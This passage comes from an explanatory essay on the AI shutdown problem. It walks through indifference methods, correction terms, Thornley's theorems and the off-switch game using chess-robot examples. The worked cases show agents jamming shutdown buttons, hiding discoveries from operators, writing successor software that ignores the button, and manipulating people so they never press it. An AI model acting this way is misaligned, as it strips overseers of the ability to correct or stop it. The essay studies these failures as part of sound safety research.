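| Truthfulness | 1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | α3 = 2,200 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing various other measures of the world | −1 to 0 | α4 = 2,100 |
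| Task | The ordinary work | −100 to 100 | α5 = 1 |

The assistant calculates both penalties by comparison with doing nothing. The weights must fall from the top of the table to the bottom, and they must also satisfy three conditions. Here B is the largest size of the task score, 100, and c_min is the mildest low-impact penalty short of zero, which we can set at −0.1:

- α1 > α3 + α4/2 + B·α5, which holds because 3,500 is more than 2,200 + 1,050 + 100 = 3,350.
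- α3 > α4/2 + B·α5, which holds because 2,200 is more than 1,050 + 100 = 1,150.
- α4 > (2B / |c_min|)·α5, which holds because 2,100 is more than 200 / 0.1 = 2,000.

The first condition makes waiting better than not waiting, whatever happens to the other scores. If a robot waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at chess, it scores 3,500 − 2,200 − 2,100 − 100 = −900. A robot that doesn't wait scores at most −3,500 + 2,200 + 100 = −1,200, even if it is truthful, has no impact and wins every game. Similarly, the second condition makes telling the truth better than lying, and the third makes the smallest recognized impact worse than any loss at chess. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-round game waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and pursues the task only within those limits.

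The ranking works because all the scores are bounded. If the task score had no upper limit, a high enough score would outweigh deference, as in an ordinary weighted sum.

However, the agent still maximizes a single number. Nayebi says that the gaps between the weights avoid his earlier impossibility result, but the same argument would apply if the agent could replace its weighted sum with a larger constant. He includes a low-impact measure that penalizes changes to the agent's values. But under his definition, REWIRE replaces all later rewards, so the agent would incur that penalty at most once and receive the larger reward forever. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent being unable to take such an action.

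### What the guarantee costs

The robot always waits, so somebody has to approve everything it does. If it asked before each of its 100 games and the operators took ten minutes to reply, it would spend nearly 17 hours waiting. It could ask once for the whole day, but the operators would then be approving games they hadn't seen. It also can't switch itself off without permission, even if it discovers it is about to do harm, because under the deference score this counts the same as any other unapproved action.

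The low-impact score limits the robot further. With the weights above, the smallest recognized impact lowers its total by 210, more than the 200-point difference between the worst result and the best. The robot will therefore choose a message with no measured impact over one with a little, no matter how many games it loses by doing so.

Once the robot waits, tells the truth and has the least possible impact, it can still choose which true message to send, which leaves some room for manipulation. In Nayebi's proof, the robot chooses the message with the best expected task score, given how the person is likely to respond. Suppose approval leads to 100 wins and refusal to none, and two true messages have equally little measured impact. If one gets approval 80% of the time and the other 95%, the robot sends the second, even if the first contains what the operators most need to know. Nayebi relies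 on the low-impact score to block messages that are true but misleading, which works only if the score's measures capture the harm.

The guarantee also becomes harder to keep over many rounds, because the later consequences of waiting could outweigh a small immediate gain from it. Nayebi's proof requires each round to count less than a third as much to the agent as the one before, even in the most favourable case, and less than about 5% as much if the mildest penalty is −0.1. For an agent that plans further ahead, he relies on clipping the rewards, which must limit how much later rounds can add.

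In this design, new agents obey the button because Nayebi defines creating an agent as an action that copies the five scores. This satisfies the fourth requirement by assumption, but it doesn't give the agent the reason Soares and colleagues asked for to choose obedient successors over others.

The scores would also have to be accurate. Nayebi allows for errors in learning them and gives an upper limit on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact. With the chess weights and perfect planning, keeping that limit below 1% would require the learned total to be correct to within about 0.024 on a scale from −10,200 to 5,800. These weights only just meet the third condition, and wider gaps would allow larger errors. Nayebi says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and he leaves the question of how well people can estimate the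 five scores to later work.

Even a perfect version would not guarantee good results. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 to people and shutting down is worth −1, but the person in charge approves every request. The assistant waits, tells the truth and obeys, and people end up with −2. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi must assume that the person refuses whenever acting looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average.

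## Replacing the fixed payoff with a correction that follows the plan

The chess robot's shutdown payoff went wrong because it stayed at 100 while the number of games the robot could win went up or down. One remedy is to have the robot calculate the payoff from whatever plan it is considering. Holtman calls this a major insight of Armstrong's. Designers can program the agent to compute the balance between the two goals, so they don't have to compute it beforehand.

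### Armstrong's 2010 proposal

The AI system in Armstrong's 2010 report has a reason to try to seize the detonator that people would use to blow it up. Armstrong wanted to remove that reason without needing to know what the system values. If the system didn't care whether the explosives went off, seizing the detonator would only make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail, so it would probably leave the detonator alone and people could still use it.

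He puts a chance event, X, between the detonator and the explosives. If X comes out as 1 the explosives go off, and if it comes out as 0 they don't. He then adjusts the system's utility function, u. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the moment of X. Let E1 be those in which X comes out as 1 and E0 those in which it comes out as 0, and write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average utility in each group. A world in E0 keeps its old utility. A world ω in E1 gets

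u(ω) − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has defected and now expects an average utility of 90 if the explosives fail and 5 if they go off. The correction adds 85 to every world with an explosion, which raises their average to 90. Explosion worlds that scored 7 and 3 now score 92 and 88, so their order is unchanged. If the system has cooperated instead, the averages might be 40 and 4, and the correction is 36. Nobody has to know what the 90 and the 40 stand for, or which histories count as defection.

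Armstrong proves that the adjusted function is indifferent between the two results of X after every history, and that the system's decisions before X do not depend on the probability of an explosion. He would like X to be a quantum measurement, so that this probability stays constant. A measurement that could always come out either way also keeps U(E0) defined. If the system worked out that the explosives were certain to go off, U(E0) would be an average over worlds with zero probability, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. The operators can make an explosion extremely likely, but they should leave some chance that it fails.

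### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapt the technique to their three-step model. Their combined function is still a switch, but the agent gets an extra amount, f(a1), after a press:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o ∉ Press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o ∈ Press

f(a1) = E[U_N | O ∉ Press; a1] − E[U_S | O ∈ Press; a1].

The correction term f has two parts. The part with U_N is a bonus equal to the work value of the first action. It compensates the agent for the work it would have done if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. The part with U_S is a penalty equal to whatever the agent expects to get from shutting down. It cancels out even a generous shutdown payoff, so the agent gains nothing by causing a press.

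For the chess robot, the expected U_S after a press is just the shutdown payoff, c. Two payoffs that led the robot to misbehave under the plain switch now give the same result:

| First action | f at c = 0 | f at c = 150 | Total after a press, at either payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 100 | −50 | 100 |
| BLOCK | 98 | −52 | 98 |
| PRESS | 98 | −52 | 98 |

Since c cancels out, the programmers no longer need an exchange rate between work and shutdown. If they count ten points for each win instead of one, the bonus also grows tenfold, and if they multiply U_S by a thousand, the penalty grows a thousandfold.

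The agent can calculate f even though doing so requires it to predict what it will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. This is possible because f depends only on the first action, which is in the past by the time the agent chooses its second. It adds the same amount to every option, so the option with the highest U_S + f is also the one with the highest U_S. The agent can therefore work out its second action from U_S alone if somebody presses and from U_N alone if nobody does, then take the two averages and subtract one from the other to get f. Soares and colleagues call the first half of this argument Theorem 3: an agent that observes a press acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U_S. That meets the first of the five requirements. They add that an agent with many steps would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, which their model leaves out.

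The robot also no longer has a reason to exaggerate its prospects, as it did when the operators set the payoff from its answer. It now estimates them for its own planning, which an inflated guess would only make worse.

### The example again

The three actions now have these expected utilities, with the same setback and windfall that upset the fixed payoff:

| First action | As planned | After a setback | After a windfall |
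|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 100 | 60 | 150 |
| BLOCK | 98 | 58 | 148 |
| PRESS | 98 | 58 | 148 |

WORK wins each time by two games, the number the other actions give up. The chance of a press doesn't affect any of the numbers. Theorem 4 generalizes this. If one first action has a higher work value than another, the agent prefers it. The proof takes three steps.

1. If nobody presses, the agent gets U_N, so its expected utility is the work value, v_N(a1).
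2. If somebody presses, the agent expects E[U_S | O ∈ Press; a1] + f(a1). The penalty in f cancels the expected U_S and leaves the bonus, which is also v_N(a1).
3. Whatever the probability p of a press, the average is (1 − p) · v_N(a1) + p · v_N(a1) = v_N(a1).

The agent will therefore not give up any work value to change the chance of a press. The correction also stops a likely press from making up for terrible work, as it could under the best fixed payoff. The alarming act, which made the operators 99% likely to press and scored −400 if they didn't, came within five games of WORK when the payoff was 100. With the correction, it scores −400 whether or not they press. An act that made a press certain would still be a problem because, as Holtman points out, the bonus would then be an average over cases that can't happen, so it would be undefined.

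Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, later treated the correction as a general tool for changing an agent's goal. The agent receives a reward equal to the difference between two expected values, so that it neither resists the change nor tries to bring it about. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at the door of a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Half of the guests are adults, and the robot judges age correctly two times in three. Judging honestly is worth about 0.5 per guest to the robot, but giving everybody a wristband is worth 0.99 because human inspectors check only one guest in a hundred. A correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar cancels what it would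 gain from extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging by appearance, though it still serves anyone who has a wristband.

### Planning as if no press will come

By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly like an agent that maximizes U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues to maximize U_N. On a literal reading, it therefore meets the fifth requirement, to maximize U_N in all other respects.

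The robot knows that WORK carries a 20% chance of a press, so it doesn't hold the false belief, but that probability has no effect on its choice. Armstrong had considered making an AI system believe that nobody would ever push its button. He rejected the idea because "the button" is hard to define in basic terms and because the effects of giving false beliefs to a very capable system are unpredictable. A comment on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* adds that, after a press, such a system would know that an event it had considered impossible had just happened.

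The robot makes some of the mistakes that the false belief would cause, even though it doesn't hold that belief. Suppose it can take either a prize before noon that is worth five wins or a prize after noon that is worth six, but not both, and the operators are almost certain to press the button at noon. The robot waits for the larger prize and almost certainly gets neither. Armstrong proves more generally that, in his own variant of the method, an agent puts off an action for a larger gain later even if it knows that its goal will have changed by then.

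Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. If persuading the operators not to press it takes only a minute the robot would otherwise spend idle, doing so scores 100, the same as leaving them alone, so U favors neither. If the robot could use parts from the button to run faster and win one more game, it would take the button apart, because that scores 101. Armstrong says that a system might dismantle the set-up for raw materials, and that people must combine indifference with more active measures. *Learning values versus indifference* similarly says that an indifferent agent that learns its goals has no incentive to manipulate the learning process or to preserve it.

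### Machines that ignore the button

The lack of interest in shutdown is more serious when the agent builds other machines. On the building site, U_S gave 10 after a press if the machinery's software obeyed the button and 2 if it didn't. Suppose the obedient software takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the work value from 100 to 99.9:

| Software | Work value | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press |
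|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99.9 | 10 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, and expects to be better off by 0.1 even if somebody presses it. The correction f subtracts the expected U_S, so whatever the agent loses in U_S it gets back in f. If the running cranes were a catastrophe with a U_S of −1,000,000, f would be 1,000,100 and the total would still be 100. Theorem 6 states that, in general, the agent prefers an action that is better than another by ε in work value and worse by δ in expected U_S after a press, however small ε is and however large δ is. The fixed-probability mixture, despite its faults, gave the agent some reason to write the obedient software, which this correction does not.

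Arbital considers the minus sign itself a warning, and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." It adds that, by the same argument, an agent that can rewrite its own code won't keep its shutdown function if removing it brings even a slight gain in U_N, because the correction offsets the disaster that would follow a press. Theorem 3 guarantees a shutdown only if the agent still has U when someone presses the button.

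Utility indifference therefore fails the fourth requirement completely. Soares and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for any agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the button, since a U_N maximizer would always take the extra 0.1. An agent that will give up any U_N to keep its machines obedient has to depart slightly from maximizing U_N before the button is pressed.

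### The coin and the arm

Theorem 4 rules out actions that give up work value to influence the button, but not actions that raise the work value by influencing the button. The second kind becomes possible once the agent can learn something besides whether the button has been pressed, because the work value is an average over only the cases where it hasn't been.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 from U_N if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average U_N without a press is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction raises the agent's utility to the same 10. The agent therefore builds the arm,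 since that gives it 10 instead of 5.

The coin still lands tails half the time. As with the lottery ticket under the fixed-probability mixture, the agent behaves as if committing to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck, however unlikely good luck is. This breaks the third requirement, because the agent causes the button to be pressed. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button.

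The second requirement fails in the same way. If an arm already pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it, because that would raise the average without a press from 0 to 5. The consequences are worse when operators take the place of the arm. Suppose there is an even chance that the chess robot will discover how to frighten its opponents into forfeiting, which would bring 150 wins instead of 100. The operators press the button if they notice this, and not otherwise. If they always notice, every day without a press is an ordinary day, and WORK is worth 100. If the robot gives up two games to hide the trick, so that nobody ever presses, WORK is worth 0.5 × 148 + 0.5 × 98 = 123, so the robot hides it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent has an incentive to change people's behavior if it expects them to shut it down after news that is very good according to U_N. Since U_N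 may be mistaken, these may be exactly the cases the button is meant for.

The agent's gambling also undermines the fifth requirement. The agent maximizes U_N in the sense of Theorem 5, but it does so by ignoring every case in which it has arranged to be shut down.

### Armstrong's 2015 variant

Armstrong's paper for the same 2015 workshop keeps the chance event from his 2010 report, which the rule of Soares and colleagues leaves out. The operators' signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent changes from U_N to

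U_S − E(U_S | the signal gets through) + E(U_N | the signal is blocked),

plus constants from any earlier changes. U_S could equally be a corrected version of the ordinary goal, so the method covers any change of goal that the operators signal in the approved way. It requires that the agent can produce only bounded amounts of utility.

In the coin example, suppose a wire blocks the signal one time in a billion, whatever the agent does. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the bonus is now what the agent would have got if the arm had pressed and the wire had blocked the signal, instead of the average over all the cases without a press. The coin would still show tails, so that amount is 0. Building the arm is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent has no reason to build it unless it can tamper with the wire.

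The agent can still make terrible bets. After a press, its score depends on what would have happened if the wire had blocked the signal, so it plans for that one case in a billion. If it expected a press, it would accept an outsider's offer of one extra win if the signal is blocked, in return for everything it owns if the signal gets through.

Soares and colleagues write in one sentence that the variant averts the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour, but that agents still act as if they had incorrect beliefs and so take bad gambles. Armstrong's own paper supports the criticism but not the first claim. He concedes in a footnote that the agent may have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its goal, and might create subagents without it, though he hopes that a small tweak would help. He also accepts that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny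 gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug". The formula is consistent with this, because it still subtracts the expected U_S, so an agent that leaves its cranes running after a press gets the loss back, as before. The random event does prevent the trick with the coin.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem, despite several attempted repairs. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete the correction without losing any expected reward, and suggest shrinking the penalty by a small fraction so that the agent has some reason to keep it. A larger fraction would bring back a preference about whether the button is pressed. They also consider making the goal depend on what would have happened under some default behaviour, which the agent can't influence, but people then lose actual control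 over the button. Holtman instead calculates the correction from the situation when the button is pressed and adds a penalty for losing the means to shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* rewards the agent as if it had refused to be changed, with a small bonus for accepting.

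## Whether any way of combining the two can work

Every combination of U_N and U_S so far has failed at least one of the five requirements. The problem could be the particular formulas, or the idea of an agent that maximizes any single function. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, asked Benja Fallenstein, who had worked on the 2015 paper, whether every U that makes an agent maximize U_N until the shutdown button is pressed and U_S afterwards must have the same bad consequences as the correction term, even if U doesn't simply add something to U_S.

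### Fallenstein's answer to Tegmark

Fallenstein answered that the question is either trivial or not yet precise. Fallenstein argued in terms of policies rather than utility functions. In the three-step model, a policy consists of a first action and a rule for choosing the second action after each observation. Two utility functions that lead to the same policy lead to the same behaviour, even if their formulas differ.

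For the second action, the agent should do what is best by U_S if the button has been pressed, and what is best by U_N otherwise. The first action is harder, because the agent doesn't yet know whether anyone will press, and "maximize U_N" could mean several things. Under the correction term, it means choosing the action with the highest work value, which is the average of U_N over the cases without a press. Accepting that meaning fixes the whole policy, and every function that produces that policy makes the agent build the arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails.

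The following function, for example, doesn't add anything to U_S:

U(a1, o, a2) = v_N(a1) if a2 is the best second action, and v_N(a1) − 1 otherwise.

"Best" here means best by U_S after a press and by U_N without one. An agent with this function shuts down after a press and keeps working otherwise. In the coin example, it still scores 10 for building the arm and 5 for watching.

The premise a designer can drop is the one that defines "maximize U_N" for the first action. The agent could instead plan its morning as if it would keep working after the button is pressed. Building the arm would then score no higher than watching, as in Armstrong's 2015 variant, but the agent on the building site would still write the software that ignores the button.

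Fallenstein concluded that finding a better meaning is not a mathematical problem, because someone has to judge which meanings are acceptable before there is anything to prove. This falls short of the general impossibility result Tegmark asked about, but it implies that rearranging the formula is pointless unless the agent's choice of first action also changes.

### Indifference against sensible bets

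A later proof starts from behaviour. It sets two conditions on an agent that has an ordinary goal U and is supposed not to care about some event, such as a press of its button:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the event's probability.

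Sane pure bets is a weaker version of the fifth requirement, that the agent otherwise maximizes U_N. Weak indifference follows from one reading of the second and third requirements. An agent that violates weak indifference gives up some U, whether or not the event happens, just to make the event more or less likely.

The proof uses a story about a war that either Northland or Southland will win. The agent should make money by betting on the result without caring who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side, and a winning bet pays 1. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender and has a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

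| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers NS to NN. SS is better than NS whoever wins, so by weak indifference the agent prefers SS to NS. It also prefers SN to SS by sane pure bets, and NN to SN by weak indifference. These preferences are circular. A similar example exists for any U that scores at least two outcomes differently, and a button press can replace Northland's victory. So no agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without having circular preferences.

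This explains a pattern in the earlier failures. An agent that maximizes a fixed function always bets sensibly, so in some situations it will accept a loss to influence whether the button is pressed. The fixed-probability mixture gives up sensible betting instead. With equal weights, it scores NN and SS at 0.5 and NS and SN at 0.4, so it bets on the country that its courier is about to persuade to surrender. An agent with the correction term would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press its button.

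Both conditions are open to dispute. A press can be evidence that things are going badly, and it isn't obvious that an agent should ignore this. Sane pure bets can require an agent to do something terrible. Suppose an AI system has the task of raising human intelligence. It could run careful studies and cooperate with people throughout, or it could release a virus that makes people cleverer but also makes them love the system and never want to switch it off. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner, so under sane pure bets the system should release it, even though people would then have less control over the system.

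The proof came with the advice that a designer should choose where to break one of the conditions, so that the damage has a known limit. The million-dollar bet shows that the correction term provides no such limit.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley drops utility functions and starts from an agent's preferences between prospects. In his basic situation, the agent can prevent a press, cause one or leave the button alone, and its choice changes only the probability of a press. Tampering takes no time away from the agent's work, as when the chess robot uses an idle minute to change its operators' minds.

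By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what follows no press to what follows a press will reliably try to prevent one. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six premises:

| Premise | What it requires | What dropping it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | The value of shutdown could vary with the other options |
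| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and uses the prediction now | An agent that can't think one step ahead, which would hardly be useful |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent cares about what follows, not about having tampered | An agent with an aversion to tampering |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference | No clear benefit for shutdown |
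| Transitivity | If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | No clear benefit for shutdown |
| Better Chances | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X | An agent that makes little sense under uncertainty |

In the proof, the agent doesn't care about the tampering itself, so how good playing on is doesn't depend on which of the three actions it took, and neither does how good being shut down is. The actions therefore differ to the agent only in how likely they make each outcome. Suppose the chance of a press is 5% after prevention, 20% after leaving the button alone and 80% after provocation. An agent that would rather play on then prefers prevention, and an agent that would rather be off prefers provocation.

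Theorems 1 and 2 assume a plain switch with a shutdown payoff, and they show that some payoff makes a given action worthwhile even if the agent loses something by taking it. Thornley's theorem covers agents without a shutdown utility function, and there any preference is enough to make the agent tamper, because tampering loses it nothing. For example, the chess robot with a payoff of 95 left the button alone when jamming it meant losing two games, but it prefers 100 games to that payoff, so it would jam the button if it lost nothing by doing so. Nayebi's result about a single reward function is narrower, since it assumes an environment with a special action that rewires the reward.

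An agent could still avoid this problem if it had no preference about the button. The Second Theorem makes this unlikely for an agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must find them exactly equal, so by transitivity anything it prefers to X, it also prefers to Y.

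Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its working life can be short or long, and it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 pairs of one short life and one long life, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so it prefers one life to the other in at least 30. An agent that prefers better work to worse will usually care whether it is shut down, and by the First Theorem it will act on that preference when tampering requires no sacrifice.

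The Third Theorem covers tampering that takes time or energy, as it usually does. It concerns patient agents, which accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Compare any history in which the agent keeps running with the same history cut short by a press of the shutdown button. If the agent likes the longer history at least as much, then trading an early loss for a large enough later gain makes that history better still, so the agent would accept the loss to avoid being shut down. If it prefers the shorter history, it would pass up an early gain to be shut down. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards a day without discoveries as no different from being off. It would give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow.

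Designers could make the agent impatient by rewarding early results more than late ones. Thornley notes that an agent becomes less useful as it becomes more impatient, and that even a slightly patient one will sometimes accept a loss in order to tamper. Training an aversion to tampering has the same weakness as penalties in U_N, since it might cover only the methods the designers had thought of. Thornley adds that nobody yet knows how to check how general or strong such an aversion is.

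The Second Theorem does not apply to the correction term, because the term's payoff for shutting down rises when a better alternative becomes available. Thornley counts this as a violation of Option Set Independence. Suppose an agent can either win 60 games or shut down, and the correction gives both options the same payoff. If the agent can also win 100 games, the correction raises the shutdown payoff to match that of winning 100, so the agent prefers shutting down to winning 60. The example fits a shutdown payoff that depends on the best plan available, but it fits the 2015 formula less clearly, because there the correction depends on the first action the agent has already taken.

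Thornley examined each premise and found none that a designer could clearly drop while keeping the agent both useful and willing to shut down. He regards the theorems as a guide in the search for a workable design, because any agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one premise.

### A gap in place of a tie

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that completeness is the premise that must be dropped. It compares three outcomes for a chess robot. In A1 nobody presses the shutdown button and the robot wins 60 games, in A2 nobody presses it and the robot wins 100, and in B somebody presses it and the robot shuts down. A useful robot will put effort into turning A1 into A2. A robot that leaves its button alone will make no effort to move between B and either A1 or A2. If its preferences were complete, it would have to value B the same as both A1 and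 A2. It would then value A1 and A2 equally, but it prefers A2.

An agent that gives each of these outcomes one fixed number therefore can't behave the way people want. That behaviour requires a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is improved. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint.

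However, an agent with incomplete preferences may find a way to act as if they were complete. Suppose the robot's prospects are 40% A1, 10% A2 and 50% B. It could cause a press in some cases that were heading for A1, and prevent one in equally many that were heading for B, bringing those to A2 instead. Its prospects would then be 10% A1, 40% A2 and 50% B. The chance of a press is still 50% and the work is better on average, so the trade looks like a pure gain. But the operators would no longer decide when the press happens. Researchers call this trammelling.

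In the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley replied that tampering uses time or energy, so it also makes the outcomes with a press slightly worse, and the trade is no longer a pure gain. Another commenter pointed out that tampering may not use any extra time or energy. The system may have spare moments, and making up data for its operators can take less effort than collecting it. If the button needs maintenance, letting it break may take the least effort. The commenter also noted that the agent must refuse to accept even a tiny loss when the button is pressed in exchange for a huge gain when it isn't.

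### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley's design creates the gap deliberately. His agent has preferences between histories in which it shuts down at the same time, and none between histories of different lengths. He calls this condition POST. To test it, he imagines an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow a shutdown or resist it:

| Action | Paperclips if its life is short | Paperclips if its life is long | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips |
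|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length its life might have. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips whether its life turns out short or long, so it allows shutdown. Either action could lead to a short or a long life, so the agent isn't choosing between the two lengths and doesn't pick an action at random. The argument assumes that resisting uses up resources the agent could have spent on its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always true.

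The comparison often gives no answer, for example when an investment loses a dollar if the agent's life is short and gains three if it is long. Thornley therefore adds conditions from which he derives a fuller rule. Under this rule, the agent adds up its expected utility for each length of life, ignoring how likely each length is. It is then willing to invest, since a gain of three outweighs a loss of one.

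The rule is a fixed-probability mixture with equal weights, so it has the same weakness. One of Thornley's examples comes close to showing this weakness. Suppose the agent thinks that surviving an attempt to resist would show that it is powerful, and that powerful agents make more paperclips. Resisting might then bring 0 paperclips in a short life and 10 in a long one, while allowing shutdown still brings 1 and 3. If a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, the totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so the agent resists.

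Thornley replies that surviving after only a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put hardly any effort into resisting. In his illustration, the chance of an early shutdown falls only from 0.9 to 0.8999. This is a good answer here, but it doesn't obviously help with the lottery ticket, where the agent creates the link itself by arranging to be shut down early if the ticket loses.

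Thorstad compares such an agent to a tax dodger who doesn't pay because, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid. He wrongly ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered this kind of objection with the example of someone who offers to protect a parked car for $10. The owner would be making a mistake to refuse on similar grounds, because he prefers paying and keeping his windscreen to not paying and losing it. Thornley's agent has no matching preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

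This reply answers the charge of bad reasoning but leaves a practical problem, because the agent's users may well care how long it works. If running out of power counts as a shutdown, a robot with this rule would not give up a single game to recharge, even if a full battery would let it win a thousand more. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit.

Thornley relies on practical considerations to meet the requirement about successors. An agent that wants helpers can most easily copy itself, and the copies will share its lack of preference. Building a capable helper without that trait would probably take a training process, which people could watch for. But these considerations give the agent no positive reason to prefer obedient helpers.

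### What a request changes

Thorstad's main objection is that the First Theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A request can change that preference, as when a dog prefers to keep its find until it is told to drop it. He therefore adds a step to Thornley's situation, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down and the agent takes the request into account before it chooses.

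The shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the chess robot expects that if it plays on, it will win 100 games, worth 1 each, unless there is a disaster, which it scores at −10,000. It puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and values being off at 0, so playing on is worth 89.9. If a request raises its estimate of disaster to 5%, playing on is worth −405, and it prefers to be off. All of Thornley's premises can still hold, and the First Theorem then implies that the robot will try to get itself shut down.

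The request also becomes part of the history. An agent might not care in general whether it has tampered with a button, but if it cares about what people want, it will care whether it tampered after they asked it to stop. Such an agent violates the premise of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad concludes that anyone who uses the theorem to argue that there is a serious danger must also show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning. He grants Thornley's point that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want, but he thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do so is still very different from one that would cause a catastrophe against people's express wishes.

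Defenders of the theorem have at least two answers. One is that the robot changed its mind because its utility function scored the disaster at −10,000, whereas the mistake in U_N that makes programmers want to press the button may be that it scores the disaster as a success. In that case, a request would teach the robot that people are about to interrupt something it values.

The other answer is that an agent can interfere before anyone asks it to shut down. A dog that drops things on command may still learn to eat them out of sight. Similarly, the robot that earned 70 points for matching its operators' command would have obeyed a press, but it did better by jamming the button first. The First Theorem applies to this earlier step if "a request" replaces "a press". Thorstad could reply that an agent with enough respect for human preferences wouldn't want to prevent the request either. That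 may be true, but the argument then depends on how much respect the agent has and whether its designers got that right.

Thorstad's criticism is therefore a strong objection to the forecast that capable agents will resist shutdown, but it is less useful to a designer who wants an agent that leaves the shutdown button alone even if its goal is wrong.

### Agents unsure of their goal

Thorstad's point about beliefs comes from the off-switch game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The robot in the game tries to maximize what a human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

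Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good or bad and stops only the bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot waits because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks. This doesn't require anyone to write a shutdown function or choose a payoff. The goal is still a single function, but the robot is uncertain what that function is, whereas the agent in the 2015 model is certain of U_N.

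The incentive to wait for the human disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, and the human mistakenly stops it one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10.

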